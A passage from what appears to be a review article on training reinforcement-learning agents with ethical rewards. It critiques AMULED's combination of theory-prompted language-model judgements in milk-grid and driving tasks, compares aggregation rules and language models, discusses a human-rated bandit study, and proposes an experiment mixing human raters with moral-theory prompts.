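| Care | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 60.0 | 12.0 |
| Social justice | 16.0 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 68.0 | 14.3 |
| "Moral agent" | 15.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 53.8 | 9.2 |

In the milk grid, care ethics alone did as well as all five clusters together, using a fifth of the queries. Combining theories was therefore unnecessary there, although a designer could not have known in advance that care would be the best choice.

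In the driving environment, agents trained on any single moral cluster caused significantly more collisions than AMULED. This is the article's best evidence for combining judgements, but it doesn't show that the variety of moral theories was responsible. Five answers from one imperfect judge can be more reliable than one if some of the mistakes cancel out. Dubey and colleagues don't report a test that would separate the two explanations, such as merging five differently worded care prompts in the same way and comparing the result with AMULED.

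The consequentialist agent rarely changed lanes, rescued few women and collided often. Dubey and colleagues describe it as favouring inaction. Consequentialists have no reason to prefer inaction, since they judge acts and omissions alike by their results. GPT-4o-mini showed a general tendency towards inaction in the omission bias tests described earlier, but agents trained on its other four clusters changed lanes 60 to 76 times per drive. The behaviour therefore seems to come from how the model applied the consequentialist prompt.

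The "moral agent" prompt did worse than most of the named clusters, especially with sleeping babies, and its wording may be part of the reason. According to the preprint, the researchers replaced only the sentence that listed the credences. They kept the next sentence, an instruction for the model to use its credences in the moral theories, even though the prompt no longer supplied those credences.

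### The aggregation rules compared

The same five belief vectors can also produce a reward through majority vote, maximum belief or the plain mean. The table shows the results for agents trained with each rule.

| Rule | Steps to milk | Crying reached | Sleeping woken | Collisions | Lane changes | Women rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMULED's rule | 14.2 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 54.2 | 13.6 |
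| Majority vote | 14.0 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 42.5 | 13.5 |
| Maximum belief | 14.8 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Mean | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33.6 | 12.2 |

In the milk grid, agents trained with AMULED's rule did significantly better than those trained with the mean, with both kinds of babies, but did not differ significantly from those trained with majority vote or maximum belief. On the road, they rescued significantly more women than agents trained with maximum belief. They did not differ significantly from agents trained with the mean in collisions or rescues, but made far more lane changes. These results support a narrower claim than Dubey and colleagues' conclusion that their rule outperforms voting and averaging.

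The rules may still differ in ways these tests missed. Many of the p-values are exactly 1.000, which suggests a strict correction for multiple comparisons, and such a correction can hide modest differences. But combining the clusters mattered much more for safety than the choice of rule. In the driving task, agents trained with any of the four rules had between 2.0 and 2.7 collisions, compared with 3.5 to 8.7 for agents trained on a single cluster.

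The mean's poor result in the milk grid is hard to interpret because AMULED's rule also weights beliefs by agreement and raises them to the fifth power. Suppose two moves have average beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4. Raising these to the fifth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.88 and 0.12, so the better move's reward advantage grows from 0.20 to 0.77. With the same KL penalty, an agent trained on the plain mean has a much weaker incentive to change its behaviour.

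Without further controls, AMULED's gain over the plain mean cannot be credited to the way it handles conflict. One such control is the plain mean raised to the fifth power. If it matched AMULED, the weighting by agreement would have contributed nothing. Another is the weighted mean without the power. Lowering the KL penalty weight for the plain mean would also make the comparison fairer. In the example with two moves, a weight of about 0.65 would give the mean as much influence as AMULED's rule has at 2.5. Dubey and colleagues do not report tuning the penalty separately for each rule.

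Majority vote did about as well as AMULED in the grid, which fits the idea that the size of the reward gaps matters. It gives 1 to the winning move and 0 to the rest, without weighting by agreement. The result for maximum belief fits less well. Dubey and colleagues rescale its scores to sum to 1, which often leaves them about as even as the mean's, but its agent treated the babies as well as AMULED's did. The mean also did well on the road without any sharpening, so the size of the gaps is probably not the whole explanation.

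### Other language models and spatial mistakes

AMULED's results depended heavily on the language model. Dubey and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with three open models but kept the five clusters and the merging rule.

With Mistral NeMo, the agent in the milk grid reached only 2.2 crying babies, fewer than it would have without ethical training, and woke 2.8 sleeping ones. With the smaller Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters), the agent reached 4.0 and woke 1.1, but on the road it had 16.1 collisions per drive. Merging five clusters therefore does not make up for a weak judge, presumably because all five share its weaknesses.

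The larger Llama 3.1 model, with 70 billion parameters, gave mixed results. In the grid, its agent reached an average of 4.8 crying babies and woke 0.8 sleeping ones, but it took an average of 20 steps and did not reach the milk reliably. Pacing back and forth to collect ethical reward could explain this, but Dubey and colleagues do not describe the failed trips. On the road, the agent changed lanes only 23 times and had 2.0 collisions and 12.2 rescues. Neither the collisions nor the rescues differed significantly from GPT-4o-mini's. Dubey and colleagues call GPT-4o-mini the best model overall, but the larger Llama model looks at least as good for driving.

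The researchers attribute AMULED's imperfect routes through the grid to GPT-4o-mini's mistakes in spatial reasoning. GPT-4o, a stronger model, reasoned better about positions when given a similar prompt, but they report no agents trained on its feedback. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

A better prompt might help as much as a better model. The prompt could state which moves in the grid would wake a baby, as the driving prompt states which lanes will cause a collision. The smaller Llama model's collisions show that stating the consequences is not always enough.

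### An earlier agent trained on real human ratings

A 2023 study by Wynn and colleagues used real people's moral ratings as the reward. The task was a *multi-armed bandit*, in which each choice earns a reward but has no effect on later choices. At every step, the program offered the agent ten short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver or collecting a raffle prize. The agent picked one and received a reward roughly equal to that action's average human rating. It learned from 25 actions over 1,000 steps, then chose among 25 new ones for another 1,000 steps without further learning.

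The agent estimated the rating of a new action from its similarity to actions it had already tried. The researchers obtained these similarities from people, from language models or, as a control, from the length of each description. They counted an action as bad if its average rating was below 50 out of 100.

| Similarities based on | Bad choices while learning | Bad choices among new actions |
|---|---|---|
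| Human judgements | 38 of 1,000 | 18 of 1,000 |
| Length of the description | 594 of 1,000 | 438 of 1,000 |

Ratings of 25 actions were therefore enough to guide choices among 25 others, provided that the agent grouped actions much as people do. The closer a language model's similarities were to the human ones, the higher the average rating of the agent's choices, with a rank correlation of 0.63 for new actions. In this design, a language model helps extend human judgements to new cases without making ethical judgements itself.

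The method worked better for some values than for others. When choosing among new actions, the agent that learned fairness made about 3 bad choices in 1,000, and the agent that learned compassion made 410. These counts also depend on how many actions people rated above 50 for each value, so they do not by themselves show that compassion is harder to learn.

Wynn and colleagues also let nine language models choose actions directly, after showing them the rewards from earlier choices. Most averaged fewer than one bad choice per run, and the worst averaged 2.9. The researchers attribute the low averages to the models' earlier training on human preferences. Many of the actions are clearly good or bad, so choosing well among them is weak evidence of sound judgement in a dilemma.

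With no later consequences and only averaged ratings, the bandit task also leaves out most of what makes ethical feedback difficult.

### Combining real raters with theory-prompted models

As of October 2026, no published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained an agent on a reward that combines judgements from people with judgements from language models prompted to follow moral theories. A few studies have used judgements from only one of these sources.

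*The Ethical Decision Head* trained a driving agent on real people's preferences. The agent reached 90.3% accuracy when the environment calculated the reward directly, but stayed near 50% with a reward model learned from the raters, because it always swerved left. The paper argues that the raters rewarded apparent heroism instead of the best outcome, so the agent learned ethics as people practise it. A training failure seems at least as likely, because the paper also reports that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the preferences, and always swerving left does not look heroic. Prompting a language model to judge the same driving sequences as a utilitarian could have helped to show whether the raters had departed from utilitarianism.

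*Consistency Is Not Validity* used five moral theories but left human ratings out of the reward. Each training prompt assigned one theory to a language model, which wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from a classic novel and then judged them in pairs. Because all eight arguments came from the same theory, the reward never combined different theories. Human ratings served only to check the model's judgements. When the model preferred the same argument whichever order the pair was shown in, people had also rated that argument higher 78.5% of the time.

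Rewarding the model for good arguments made its verdicts more consistent but did not improve its moral judgement. Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The model also sounded more decisive, using more words such as "must" and "should", which the reward favoured more than any other feature of style that the researchers measured.

Other researchers have proposed adding human judgements. An and Du leave human feedback to future work. Dargasz suggests learning the reward from the same human judge who corrects the agent's reasons, though a program played that role in the prototype. Dubey and colleagues propose that people rate AMULED's decisions and that ethicists check a sample of them. These ratings and checks would test the finished agent, but human judgements would still not enter its reward.

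An experiment to fill the gap could use a milk grid in which no route reaches every crying baby without waking a sleeping one. The researchers would train three groups of agents from the same base policy, one on feedback from human raters, one on feedback from the five moral clusters, and one on both. The raters would read the same descriptions as the language model, so that differences in information would not be mistaken for ethical disagreement. If ten people each judged the same 500 states at ten seconds per judgement, the judging would take about 14 hours in total. A reward model could then estimate their verdicts for the remaining states.

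In the mixed group, the researchers would first merge the five clusters into one belief vector and the raters into another, then average the two, so that neither side had more influence just because it had more members. They would sharpen the rewards to the same degree in all three groups. People who had given no feedback would then watch pairs of trips, without knowing which agent had made them, and choose the more ethical one. The mixed agent would have to beat both of the others, because if it beat only the agent trained on the moral clusters, the human judgements alone might account for the improvement.
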